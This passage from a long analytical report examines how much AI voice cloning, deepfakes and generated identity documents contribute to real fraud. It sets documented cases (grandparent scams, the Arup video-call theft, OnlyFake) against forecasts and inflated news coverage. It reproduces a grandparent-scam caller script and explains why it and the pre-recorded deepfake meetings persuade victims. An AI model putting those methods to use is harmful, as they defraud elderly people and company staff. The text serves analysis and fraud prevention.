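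Both sides can already cite the same figures. Victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams in 2025, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of that, or about 7%, according to iTnews. One side can point out that this is a lot of money for a technology that few fraudsters had four years earlier, and the other that 93% of the losses were in complaints that did not mention AI.

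### Is it harder to persuade victims or to move the money?

A gang might be able to persuade 100 people a week to pay but have only enough mule accounts to receive 40 payments. If better voice clones let it persuade 200 people, it would still collect 40 payments. A gang with plenty of accounts would double its income.

INTERPOL's argument is strongest if gangs' earnings are limited by their ability to persuade victims. In that case, gangs with better fakes should earn more even when they use the same launderers, and gangs should spend money on AI before accounts. Europol reports that fraud centres use voice bots to screen large numbers of people and pass the promising ones to human callers. This fits the argument because it saves time for the callers who do the persuading.

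If the difficulty of moving money is what limits fraud, the price of mule accounts should rise as AI spreads, and banks that block suspicious payments should reduce losses even when the fakes improve. Hughes and colleagues tend to support this reading. They describe cashing out and other dull administrative work as a main barrier to growth in many cybercrime businesses, and they found almost no discussion of using AI agents for this work. Sundriyal and colleagues found that posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage, perhaps because each case raises its own difficulties. They would expect AI to appear in laundering first if it ever became important to the day-to-day running of these frauds.

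AI may also loosen both limits, since gangs can use it to fake identities and open accounts. Researchers would need to separate this use from its use in talking to victims. Those who doubt the data would add that the limit probably differs between a single $20 million company transfer and ten thousand small card payments, and that no public dataset follows both kinds of fraud from the first message to the final withdrawal.

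### Do unrecorded cases resemble recorded ones?

The fraud cases missing from the record could involve AI more or less often than the recorded ones. People who think AI has already changed fraud expect more often, because the best fakes go unnoticed. But the reverse is just as easy to imagine, because a cloned voice makes a memorable story that victims may be more likely to report and journalists more likely to cover, while thousands of people who paid a fake road toll never mention it.

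Estimating total losses from the official figures requires knowing how unreported frauds compare with reported ones. If victims reported one fraud in ten (an invented rate), the total would be ten times the FBI's $893 million only if unreported frauds involved AI as often as reported ones and cost victims as much on average.

A survey of randomly chosen adults, with investigators following up the frauds they reported, would help to settle this. So would a forensic search of devices from fraud cases in which no victim had mentioned AI. If INTERPOL and the security companies are right, many of those devices should contain cloning software and chatbot logs, whereas the forum researchers' view predicts mostly old scripts, contact lists and SIM cards. Bengio and colleagues' position implies that no multiplier is justified until someone draws such a sample.

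### Do few convictions mean delay or few offences?

Europol's velocity gap implies a backlog of AI-enabled fraud cases. If researchers followed every fraud reported in 2025 until its case closed, they should find little AI in the cases that closed quickly and much more in those that took years because investigators needed foreign records and forensic work. Charges that mention AI should become more common through the late 2020s, even if criminals stopped adopting new tools now.

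If AI is a minor tool, the slow cases should look much like the quick ones. Courts would go on convicting callers, couriers and money mules, and police would seldom find that the fraud had depended on AI, even after seizing the gang's computers.

A third possibility is that the people who make the fakes live where no court will ever try them, in which case the missing convictions will never come. Courts may also have already punished many AI-enabled frauds in cases whose files never mention AI.

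## Cloned voices of relatives, officials and public figures

American prosecutors have broken up several large gangs that pose as grandchildren on the telephone. In their public accounts of four such cases since 2021, they describe impostors, couriers and, in the later cases, disguised telephone numbers, but do not mention AI. If fraudsters now commonly clone relatives' voices, as several forecasters expected, evidence of it ought to turn up in cases like these. Prosecutors have convicted a man who used a cloned voice to steal money, but the voice belonged to an internet celebrity and the victims were launching a cryptocurrency.

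### The streamer's voice

In November 2026 a federal judge in Florida, Melissa Damian, sentenced David Anthony Sanchez, aged 36, to 47 months in prison. Sanchez had impersonated N3ON, a streamer on Kick with about 1.4 million followers. He convinced the organisers of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on jokes and publicity, that N3ON had agreed to promote it.

According to court records summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), Sanchez created online accounts that looked like N3ON's and wrote to the organisers both as the streamer and as the streamer's representative. He signed agreements in N3ON's name and sent a voice recording, made with AI to sound like N3ON, which confirmed that the streamer would take part. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency to accounts that Sanchez controlled,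 and he converted much of it into dollars through transactions meant to hide its origin. The court also ordered him to pay restitution, according to Stone's *Florida Man Gets 47 Months for Faking Streamer N3ON* (2026).

Most of this scheme needed no AI. Anyone can open a look-alike account or sign someone else's name. Inventing a representative was especially easy, because celebrities usually negotiate through other people and the organisers had no idea how this representative should sound. The voice clone had a narrower use, which was to reassure a careful buyer who might worry about a deal conducted entirely in writing. A few seconds of N3ON's voice would be enough. Without the software, Sanchez would have needed a good mimic or a believable reason why the buyer couldn't hear from N3ON directly.

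It is unclear how much of the $260,000 depended on the recording. When prosecutors announced the sentence, they did not say whether the organisers had asked to hear from N3ON, or whether they had already decided to pay. The recording was easy to make, since hours of a streamer's voice are available online.

Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Neither offence depends on how he produced the voice, and N3ON's name on a forged agreement would probably have been enough to support the identity-theft charge. But the evidence of AI use is stronger here than in most cases, because prosecutors put it in the court records of a case that ended in a guilty plea.

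### Grandparent scams in the American courts

The oldest of the four grandparent-scam cases is from San Diego, where a grand jury charged eight people in 2021 with a racketeering conspiracy. Prosecutors told the court that the group had taken more than $2 million from over 70 elderly people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Multiple Defendants in 'Grandparent Scam' Network Indicted for Racketeering Conspiracy*. Callers posed as a grandchild, another close relative or a friend in legal trouble. One of the eight, Jack Owuor, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 46 months, according to the department's *Defendant in 'Grandparent Scam' Network Sentenced for RICO Conspiracy Targeting Elderly Americans*. The calls came too early to be much of a test of the forecasts, since few criminals could have cloned a private person's voice in 2021.

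In 2024 prosecutors in New Jersey charged 16 people over call centres in the Dominican Republic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sixteen Defendants Charged in Connection with Transnational "Grandparent Scam"* describes a division of labour that recurs in later cases. "Openers" rang the victims and pretended to be a child or grandchild who had been in a car accident. "Closers" then took over, posing as defence lawyers, police officers or court staff, and asked for cash. "Dispatchers" sent couriers to collect it, often with false names and fake receipts. The technology that prosecutors mentioned made the calls appear to come from inside the United States.

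The Vermont case involves the most money of the four. A grand jury there indicted 25 Canadians in February 2025 over calls made from in and around Montreal. They allegedly took more than $21 million from people in Vermont and over 40 other states between the summer of 2021 and June 2024, according to the IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025). Callers posed as a grandchild who needed bail after a car crash. They said a court "gag order" barred the victims from discussing the arrest with anyone, which kept the victims from phoning the real grandchild. A supposed bail bondsman then came to the victim's home to collect the money.

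Prosecutors had already charged nine other people in that scheme, and police in Canada arrested seven more in May 2026 (IRS, *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar "grandparent scam"*, 2026). Prosecutors have not publicly accused any of the scheme's 41 defendants of cloning a voice. By October 2025 the court had sentenced about six of them (Valley News, 2025). Others are contesting the charges, including Jimmy Ylimaki, who was caught in Nicaragua and pleaded not guilty in March 2026 (IRS, *Canadian man detained in connection with "grandparent scam" indictment*, 2026).

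### Inside a call centre

The Boston case has produced the most detailed public evidence. In August 2025 prosecutors announced charges against 13 people over another group of Dominican call centres and asked the court to keep the defendants in custody. They attached a 28-page affidavit by FBI agent Terrence Dupont to that request, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for Detention* (2025). Dupont drew on police, bank and rideshare records and on the gang's messages, which investigators had obtained by searching phones and iCloud accounts. Investigators had identified more than 400 victims, with an average age of 84, and over $5 million in losses.

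The gang worked from houses equipped with desks, computers and internet telephones. Managers bought lists of elderly Americans from people who had found them on the dark web, and loaded the lists by region into ordinary telemarketing software. In one video, the leader, Oscar Manuel Castanos Garcia, uploaded a list for New Hampshire and Maine, then messaged the staff that "fresh meat" had arrived. Workers kept a scoreboard of how much each opener and closer had brought in, and took a percentage.

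Openers read from a script, which Dupont reproduced. The caller says he is the victim's grandson, waits for an answer, and then says he is the oldest one. He says he travelled to another state for a friend's funeral and drank two glasses of wine at dinner afterwards. A woman then ran a red light, he hit her car, and a breath test put him over the limit. He says he is allowed one five-minute call. He says he is ashamed, begs the grandparent to tell nobody, and gives the name of a public defender who he says can arrange bail.

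With this script, a gang has much less need for a cloned voice. The caller pauses so that the grandparent can supply a name. He explains the hurry by citing a five-minute limit and the secrecy by saying he is ashamed. A "lawyer" whose voice the victim has never heard soon takes over, so the first caller has to sound like the grandson only briefly.

Cloning would also suit this method poorly. The callers went down lists of strangers, most of whom presumably hung up or never answered. To clone a voice for each call, someone would have had to identify a grandson and find a recording of him before knowing whether the grandparent would pick up. Cloning would make more sense for a gang that researches a few wealthy families. The Dominican gang hired English speakers and might have gained more from software that let any worker sound like a young American.

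Collecting the money was expensive. Castanos Garcia typically paid the runners who received the cash about 15% of it, and a money transmitter charged 8% to send the proceeds to the Dominican Republic. Together these fees took more than a fifth of what the victims handed over, before the callers got their share. The runners sent rideshare drivers to collect packages of supposed documents from victims, and many of the drivers did not know what they were carrying. A more convincing voice would not have lowered any of these costs, which fits the view that the difficulty of moving money limits this kind of fraud at least as much as the difficulty of persuading people.

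By July 2026 Castanos Garcia and three others had pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty*. A fifth defendant, who ran his own call centre, had received a 48-month sentence.

Prosecutors have no duty to mention AI, so their silence alone would prove little. But in the Boston and Vermont cases, investigators had access to the callers' equipment or messages. Canadian police raided several of the Montreal call centres on 4 June 2024 and caught many of the defendants during calls to elderly people in Virginia. A voice-cloning program would have been a striking find and useful to prosecutors at sentencing, but the public accounts of both searches don't mention one.

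This evidence is too old to settle the matter. Most of the messages that Dupont quoted date from late 2022 and early 2023, when cheap cloning services were only just reaching the public, and the Montreal raids ended that operation in mid-2024. A gang that started in 2025 could have chosen differently. But the cases show that callers took tens of millions of dollars with little more than a script and a telephone. The FBI put US losses in 2025 from distress scams in which victims mentioned AI at just over $5 million, and the Boston group alone took about that much.

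### How a general warning became an allegation

News coverage of the Vermont case often left the impression that the gang had used cloned voices. The American broadcaster NPR, in an article republished by Michigan Public as *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents*, described the 14-page indictment, including the spreadsheets of victims' ages and household incomes and the gang's habit of calling anyone who paid a lot a "whale". Further down, in a passage about grandparent scams in general, NPR added that some perpetrators were using AI to clone the voices of victims' loved ones. This was a fair summary of official warnings, but a hurried reader could easily think it described the Montreal gang.

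The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harm from AI, which researchers use to study how often such harm occurs. Its entry *Incident 973* attributes the use of "AI-cloned voices of grandchildren" to the Canadian gang. The entry includes the word "allegedly", but prosecutors did not allege this in their announcement. One of the six news reports filed under the entry, USA Today's *Scammers accused of preying upon worried grandparents. What happened?* (2025), covers the same indictment without mentioning AI.

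A researcher who added up voice-clone losses from the database would count the gang's entire $21 million, about four times the losses the FBI recorded for AI-related distress scams in 2025.

### A cloned grandson in a Chinese court

A court in Huangshi, a city in central China, has come closest to convicting someone over a relative's cloned voice. In April 2025 a woman named Ding answered the phone and heard crying in a voice she took for her grandson's. The caller said he had injured a classmate, whose father would come for money. She gave 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) to a man named Wu, who rang the "grandson" in front of her so she could hear him again. Two other grandmothers in the city lost the same amount that day. Chen (陈, 2025), in *"耳听为虚" AI拟声骗局已让多名老人上当受骗*, a report for Chinese state television, says all three insisted they had heard their own grandson's voice.

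The court convicted Wu, the courier, of fraud and sentenced him to two years and one month. A friend had told him about a job collecting cash for at least 1,500 yuan a day, and he left the money at a remote spot without knowing who would pick it up. The callers were abroad, and the court did not try them.

The judges concluded that the gang had used AI that could closely reproduce a person's voice and hold a live conversation. One of them, Xiang Shuqing, told Chen that the court inferred this because the callers had posed as the women's grandsons and the real grandsons had never called. This reasoning doesn't distinguish AI voice cloning from ordinary impersonation, because the real grandchild doesn't make the call in any grandparent scam, including the Boston gang's.

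The court may still have been right. Wu let Ding speak to the caller a second time, when she might have been listening more carefully, and three women recognised a voice, which is stronger evidence than if only one had. Wu would have been guilty as an accomplice whether the caller was a machine or a human impersonator.

*Grandparents top AI swindlers' list* (Cao, 2026), a later article for English-language readers, omits this uncertainty and describes the voice Ding heard as a clone made with "cutting-edge artificial intelligence". Cao also quotes Wang Bin, a senior judge at China's top court, as saying that scams using relatives' cloned faces and voices succeed more often than traditional ones, but the article gives no success rates for either.

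It also describes a case more likely to yield proof of voice cloning. Late in 2025 a Beijing woman named Zhang paid 80,000 yuan to help a "grandson" who had supposedly hurt someone in a fight. When the caller asked for another 30,000 the next day, she became suspicious and rang her real grandson. Police detained eight suspects and attributed the voice to AI. If any of the eight made the calls, their devices might hold the software or the source recordings, which would be much better evidence than the victim's memory.

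An earlier Chinese case shows how little imitation a caller may need. In June 2024 an 83-year-old woman in the city of Jiangyin answered a call from someone who said "Grandma". She was a little deaf, decided from that one word that the caller was her only grandson, and chatted with him. That afternoon a caller claiming to be a police officer told her that her grandson was under arrest, and over the following days she handed over 120,000 yuan. The newspaper 浙江老年报, in *因"孙子"来电 老人被骗12万元* (2025), reported that a court convicted three people of concealing the proceeds. The report does not mention AI, and the fraud it describes could have been carried out without it.

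### Calls that led to no charge

Much of the public alarm about cloned relatives comes from calls for which nobody has stood trial. In the best-known call, in Arizona in January 2023, Jennifer DeStefano heard sobbing that she was certain was her 15-year-old daughter's. A man then demanded a $1 million ransom, which he later cut to $50,000. DeStefano learned her daughter was safe before she paid anything. She told a US Senate subcommittee that June that the police had dismissed it as a prank call.

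A Colorado mother wired $2,000 to Mexico in February 2025 after hearing what sounded like her kidnapped daughter. The police could not trace the callers or recover the money, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1008*. In Martinez, California, Deborah Del Mastro wired thousands of dollars to callers who claimed to have kidnapped her daughter. The OECD's AI-written entry on the case, *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), presents the voice cloning as fact, but its only support is the statement that scammers "used AI to mimic the daughter's voice".

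These accounts could all be accurate, but a parent's certainty is weaker evidence of cloning than it seems. People who think the voice sounds wrong hang up, lose nothing and often report nothing, so reports come disproportionately from people who paid, nearly all of whom believed the voice. If a gang with no software phoned 1,000 parents and fooled ten, several of the ten might sincerely swear that they had heard their own child.

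Other families only suspect that a voice was cloned. In 2021 an Ontario woman, Marilyn Crawford, agreed to send $9,000 to get her grandson out of jail. She recalled that the voice had sounded slightly different from his, but not enough to stop her. She and her son later wondered whether the fraudsters had used AI, according to *Her grandson's voice said he was under arrest*. A human impersonator would explain the slight difference at least as well.

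A recording of the call would help a great deal in testing whether the voice was cloned, but families almost never have one. Beijing police say that fraudsters prefer to call old people's landlines because these usually don't show the caller's number. Few of these phones record calls. A voicemail would be easier to test, but a caller who leaves one loses the chance to rush the victim into paying.

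### Impersonated officials

A politician's voice is easier to clone than a grandchild's because recordings of speeches and interviews are public. In February 2025, impostors called some of Italy's best-known business figures in the voice of Guido Crosetto, the defence minister. They asked for money to ransom journalists held in the Middle East and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Italian police traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it.

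This case is close to what the forecasters had in mind, with a familiar voice used to obtain a large payment. It also relied heavily on the story of a secret ransom, which gave the "minister" a reason to approach private citizens and gave them a reason not to check with his office. The police could freeze the account without establishing whether software, a mimic or both had produced the voice. Moratti was a private individual, but fraudsters have used the same method on company finance departments, where the sums can be much larger.

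In the United States, the impostors mostly wanted access to personal accounts. The FBI warned in May 2025 that people posing as senior American officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials. After some friendly conversation, the impostors sent a link that supposedly moved the chat to another app, and used it to get into the target's accounts. They could then contact people the target knew while posing as someone they trusted.

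That summer the State Department told its diplomats that someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voice messages for at least two of them on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Investigators in such a case may have a good recording but no payment to trace, so they may not be able to identify the sender. The FBI named no suspects in its May warning, and neither the Italian nor the American impersonations led to a publicly reported conviction that year.

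### Two recordings without a theft

In two other American cases, neither of them a fraud for money, investigators had a copy of the fake voice and knew who was responsible. In January 2024, people in Pikesville, Maryland, shared a recording in which the high school's principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish people. The school received many angry calls, and police patrolled Eiswert's home after threats. Experts who analysed the recording concluded that AI had generated it. Police and prosecutors accused Dazhon Darien, the school's athletics director, of making it. Eiswert had recently told him that his contract would not be renewed.

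Darien received four months in jail in April 2025, according to AP's *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail* (2025). He entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, a misdemeanour. In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts that the prosecution has enough evidence but does not admit guilt. That year, Maryland legislators considered a bill against using AI to impersonate people but did not pass it.

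Also in January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged Democrats from voting in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls and did not deny that the voice was synthetic. He said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

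The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, had already fined Kramer $6 million in 2024 under a law against falsifying caller ID, because the calls had displayed another person's number.

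## Deepfakes against companies: payment orders, identity checks and job interviews

In January 2024 the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) after an employee joined a video conference with a deepfake of the firm's chief financial officer. Hong Kong police came to believe that the employee had watched a recording, although people usually describe the call as a live meeting in which he talked to computer-generated colleagues.

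### The Arup payments, step by step

Hong Kong's security secretary, Tang Ping-keung, gave the fullest official account in June 2024, in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator. The employee received a phishing email from someone posing as the chief financial officer at head office in Britain, who invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Police believe the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from publicly available clips and voice recordings of the officer. The employee had no real conversation with them. After the fake officer gave an instruction, the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions through a messaging app.

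Over the following week the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, according to an early police briefing reported by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The average transfer was more than HK$13 million. Fortune (2024) reported that he had put aside some initial suspicions and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

In the early briefing, police said the fraudsters had also used WhatsApp, email and "one-to-one" video conferences with Hong Kong staff to make the scheme more believable. The one-to-one calls are hard to fit into the later account, because a recording can be played to a group but would be hard to pass off as a live person in a private call unless the call was very short. The government's answer does not mention these calls, so it is unclear whether police thought they were recordings too.

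Readers of the first news reports could easily assume the meeting was live, though the reports did not say so. The news agency AFP, in a story carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2024), quoted police as saying the employee had received "video conference calls from someone posing as senior officers". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, later wrote that the fraudsters had used deepfakes of the finance chief and other senior managers to trick the employee during a call. The government's answer mentions only one impersonated officer.

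The fraudsters used a recording, which required public footage, a script, enough time to redo the bad takes, and an audience that would not interrupt. To fake a live meeting, they would have needed to swap a face and a voice in real time, and a speaker who could answer questions about the company's finances. Tyler Chan, a senior police inspector, pointed out that subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors, and that a "boss" who claims to be very busy and leaves at once gives them no chance to ask anything. The theft fits the prediction that criminals would impersonate executives to obtain large payments, but the method was easier than the real-time impersonation Europol expected.

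Companies also need different defences against recorded deepfakes and live face swaps. Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head or answer test questions. Either test would have exposed a recording, but someone using a good live face swap might pass the first and, with enough research, the second. Ringing the real executive on a known number works against both methods.

The evidence that the fraudsters used AI is fairly good for a case that no court has heard. An Arup spokesperson told Fortune that "fake voices and images were used" and that nobody had compromised the firm's internal systems. Police reached the same view after investigating. But the government said only that police "believed" this, and did not say whether anyone had kept a copy of the video to examine. Arup also had some reason to prefer this explanation, since being fooled by a convincing deepfake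 is less embarrassing than having an employee send HK$200 million because of an email.

Police were still investigating in June 2024, and English-language reports since then mention no arrest, charge or recovery of the money. The six arrests "in connection with such scams" that Heather Chen and Kathleen Magramo reported in their February 2024 CNN article on the case appear to relate to a gang that Hong Kong police had broken up the previous August for using stolen identity cards to apply for loans, rather than to this case. Police did arrest 27 people in the third deepfake fraud they recorded in 2024, a romance and investment syndicate, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21*.

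### Later payment frauds in Hong Kong and Singapore

On 20 May 2024, three days after Fortune's report on Arup, an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a chief financial officer in Britain. The two then held a video conference for nearly 30 minutes, during which the impostor told the employee to send almost HK$4 million to a local account. Police again believed that the fraudsters had altered public videos of the executive and played them during the call. The government did not explain how the fraudsters kept the employee from asking questions during such a long call.

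These two cases noticeably raised the city's reported fraud losses. *Hong Kong police reveal small rise in number of online scams* (Lo, 2024) reported that online scams took HK$2.2 billion in the first five months of the year, up from HK$1.61 billion a year earlier, and that a police source partly blamed the deepfakes. The two cases totalled HK$204 million, about a third of the increase, but were only two of 13,097 reports. The total alone could therefore suggest, wrongly, that online fraud in general was becoming much more costly.

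The largest single fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 used voice messages. A merchant negotiated over WhatsApp to buy cryptocurrency mining equipment from what seemed to be a company in mainland China. The merchant received voice messages that appeared to come from the company's finance manager, and followed instructions to send about HK$145 million in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar, in three transfers. Police told Lo that the fraudsters had used AI.

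It is hard to judge how much the cloned voice contributed, because published accounts differ on whom it imitated. The Standard (2025) reported that the fraudsters had impersonated an acquaintance of the victim. A familiar voice would have been a strong reason to trust the payment instructions if the merchant already knew the finance manager, but if the two had never spoken, any confident stranger could have recorded the messages. Voice messages stay on the victim's telephone, so police may have had recordings to analyse, unlike in most calls to grandparents. The press accounts give the police's conclusion but not the analysis behind it.

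On 24 March 2025 a scammer posing as a chief financial officer contacted the finance director of a multinational company on WhatsApp and told him to join a video conference about restructuring the firm. By 28 March the Singapore and Hong Kong police had traced and withheld more than US$499,000 the company had lost, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). The force described the scam as involving "digital manipulation".

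Impostors can also take this much without any reported use of AI. In January 2026 Hong Kong police announced that a senior director of a multinational had transferred HK$134 million to criminals impersonating the company's chief executive. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* reports that this was the largest of 69 cases in a two-week operation against scams and money laundering. Police arrested 71 suspected money mules, including students, homemakers and security guards, but nothing suggests that any of them had spoken to the director.

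In July 2026, the Hong Kong government told legislators that police had recorded no deepfake-related scams between January and May (Hong Kong Legislative Council, *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security*, 2026). Police recorded 11,565 technology crimes in those five months, including 38 email scams. They did not count the HK$134 million fraud as a deepfake case, unless they had logged it before January.

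### Early reports from Britain and the United Arab Emirates

Fraudsters may have been cloning executives' voices as early as 2019. In March that year, the chief executive of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary after a call from someone he believed was his boss at the German parent company. He recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, Catherine Stupp reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that August. When the fraudsters called again for a second payment, he refused because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. The first payment had already moved on to Mexico and other countries, and investigators had not identified a suspect when the article appeared.

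The claim that the callers used AI came from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, the company's insurer. Kirsch had cloned his own voice with a commercial product and thought the result sounded real. This made voice cloning a plausible explanation but could not rule out a human mimic with a German accent. Forecasters and journalists have still often treated the case as the first known theft with a cloned voice.

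The case in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) involved far more money and a police investigation. Thomas Brewster of *Forbes* reported in October 2021 that Emirati authorities had asked for American help in tracing the proceeds. In January 2020, a company's branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like a director of the business and said the company was about to make an acquisition. Emails that seemed to come from the director and a lawyer supported the story, and the manager authorised transfers of $35 million.

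Emirati investigators concluded that the fraudsters had used "deep voice" technology to simulate the director's speech. They believed that at least 17 people had taken part, and traced about $400,000 to accounts at an American bank. This is the $35 million theft that Europol cited in its 2022 study of deepfakes. An investigator's finding is stronger evidence than an insurer's opinion. But this finding appears in the American court filing only to explain why the UAE wanted bank records, and nobody had to prove it to get them. The emails would also have helped make the fraud convincing, as in any business email compromise.

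### Attempts that companies caught

Several attempts to defraud companies failed and became public in 2024. Fraudsters targeting the advertising group WPP opened a WhatsApp account with a photograph of its chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a video meeting that also seemed to include another senior executive. Nick Robins-Early reported in the *Guardian* that they played a voice clone and YouTube footage of that executive, while someone impersonated Read off camera through the chat window. They sought money and personal details by asking the head of one of WPP's agencies to set up a new business. As in the Arup fraud, they held the meeting without a convincing live face.

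An employee of LastPass, which makes password software, received several calls and texts and at least one voicemail in a cloned version of the chief executive's voice. The company wrote in April 2024 that the employee ignored them because staff did not normally do business on WhatsApp and the messages were suspiciously urgent. At Ferrari, an executive received messages and then a call from someone imitating the southern Italian accent of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Daniele Lepido reported for Bloomberg that when the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

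The Ferrari call is better evidence of live voice cloning than anything in the government's account of the Arup fraud, because the caller was evidently holding a conversation. The impersonation still failed at the first question that required private knowledge. Criminals can buy tools for live impersonation. The Record reported that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime found more than ten sellers of deepfake software on the messaging app Telegram who specifically served criminal groups in Southeast Asia.

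Dozens of employees at the security company Wiz received a voice message in which the chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, seemed to ask for their login details. Rappaport said the fraudsters had cloned his voice from a conference talk, and that colleagues recognized the fake because he sounds different when he speaks in public. A stranger or a new employee might have missed the difference.

We can't estimate from these attempts how often such fraud succeeds. Stopping one makes a company look good, which is useful to companies that sell security products, as LastPass and Wiz do. Companies that pay usually have good reasons to keep quiet, and Arup wasn't publicly named until more than three months after the theft. The attempts do show how employees can catch a fake, since those at LastPass and Ferrari did so without needing to decide whether the voice was real.

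### Face swaps and stolen identity cards

The Arup fraudsters needed five bank accounts to receive the money. Criminals can rent accounts from money mules or try to open them in someone else's name, which may mean passing a check of the customer's identity card and face.

The first AI face-swapping case that Hong Kong police solved involved a gang active from September 2022 to July 2023. According to The Standard, the gang used identity cards stolen from at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts and make up to 90 loan applications to 20 banks and finance companies. Lenders approved four applications, for a total of HK$200,000 (about US$25,600). When a lender wanted to check the applicant's face, the gang used a face-swap program to imitate the card's owner, which police said had succeeded once.

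If so, at least three of the four loans and 53 of the 54 accounts did not depend on a successful face swap. The gang had more ordinary means of fraud, including 13 forged identity cards and the tools for making them, which officers seized. It had also used the stolen cards to register more than 30 prepaid SIM cards and had sent over 7,200 phishing messages in two months. Police knew of one victim of those messages.

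Police later said that the gang had used deepfakes to trick facial recognition on at least 20 occasions, Chen and Magramo reported for CNN. This figure makes the face swaps sound more effective than the earlier one did, but the two are compatible if the gang tried at least 20 times and succeeded once. That would be a failure rate of about 95%, which readers could not have inferred from the CNN report.

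Police arrested nine people, including the alleged mastermind, on suspicion of conspiracy to defraud. In its June 2024 answer, the government described the case as "detected", which in Hong Kong means police consider it solved. It mentioned no trial or verdict, so the account of the face swaps remains a police statement.

The legislator who had asked the question cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold increase in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024. Police had recorded three deepfake frauds since they began counting them separately in 2023. Both figures could be right if the study included fakes that screening software had blocked, since banks have little reason to report them all to the police.

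Another Hong Kong gang used genuine selfie videos to pass banks' facial recognition checks. Its members recruited people from mainland China to open accounts in their own names and hand over the videos. Accomplices then used the recordings when a bank asked for a live facial check. The Standard reported that police had found 184 such accounts, through which the gang had laundered about HK$274 million. Mok reports in *3 arrested in Hong Kong, mainland Chinese operation targeting money launderers* that police in Hong Kong and the mainland arrested three men.

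This gang laundered more than a thousand times as much money as the face-swap gang borrowed, although the two amounts are not directly comparable. It had little need for deepfakes because it could pay people for the use of their faces. But a bank that accepts a recording of its real customer as a live check might also accept a well-made deepfake.

### The OnlyFake prosecution

A criminal who needs only a picture of an identity document can buy one. The website OnlyFake let customers generate images of driving licences from all 50 American states and of passports from the United States and about 56 other countries. They could make the document look like a scan or like a photograph of a real card lying on a table, and order up to 1,000 at once. Its Ukrainian creator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026 to conspiring to commit fraud in connection with identification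 documents. Customers used the site to generate at least 10,000 fakes between 2021 and 2024, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

Nazarenko may have sold far more than 10,000 documents. He agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of the site. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) gives a price of $15 per document, so 10,000 sales would have brought in only $150,000. He would have had to sell 80,000 documents to earn $1.2 million, unless some cost more or the cryptocurrency he received rose in value.

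News reports generally call OnlyFake an AI service, but prosecutors did not mention AI when they announced the guilty plea. *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty*, an article on the trade site eSecurity Planet, said that, according to prosecutors, AI had made the automation possible. Nazarenko described a more gradual process to Cox. He began by editing passport scans by hand in Photoshop, and a single good fake could take a week. He then made templates and built a website that filled them in with whatever details a customer typed. He added generative AI later, once it had become mainstream.

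This is an offender's own account, given after sentencing, but it fits the charges, which go back to 2021, before AI image generators were widely available. OnlyFake certainly gave unskilled customers a new ability, as AI was predicted to do, because they no longer had to know how to forge a passport. But a template and a web form had already removed most of the need for skill. Generative AI may have made the pictures more varied or realistic, but nobody has said publicly how many of the documents it helped to produce.

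In February 2024 Cox bought a fake British passport from the site and used it to pass identity verification at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, on the first try, according to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*. Undercover FBI agents bought five documents that May and June. Prosecutors said such documents allowed customers to get around banks' identity checks and launder money, but they did not say in their announcement how many accounts customers had opened with the documents.

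The offence carried a maximum of 15 years in prison. In June 2026 the judge sentenced Nazarenko to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. The court dropped the other six counts at the prosecution's request and ordered his removal to Ukraine, according to *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026) by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

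### North Korean workers and remote job interviews

Nazarenko also told Cox that North Korean IT workers had used OnlyFake. These workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send much of their pay to the North Korean government. Some have stolen data from their employers. The workers have to look like plausible applicants on paper, get through a video interview, and then seem to be working from the right country.

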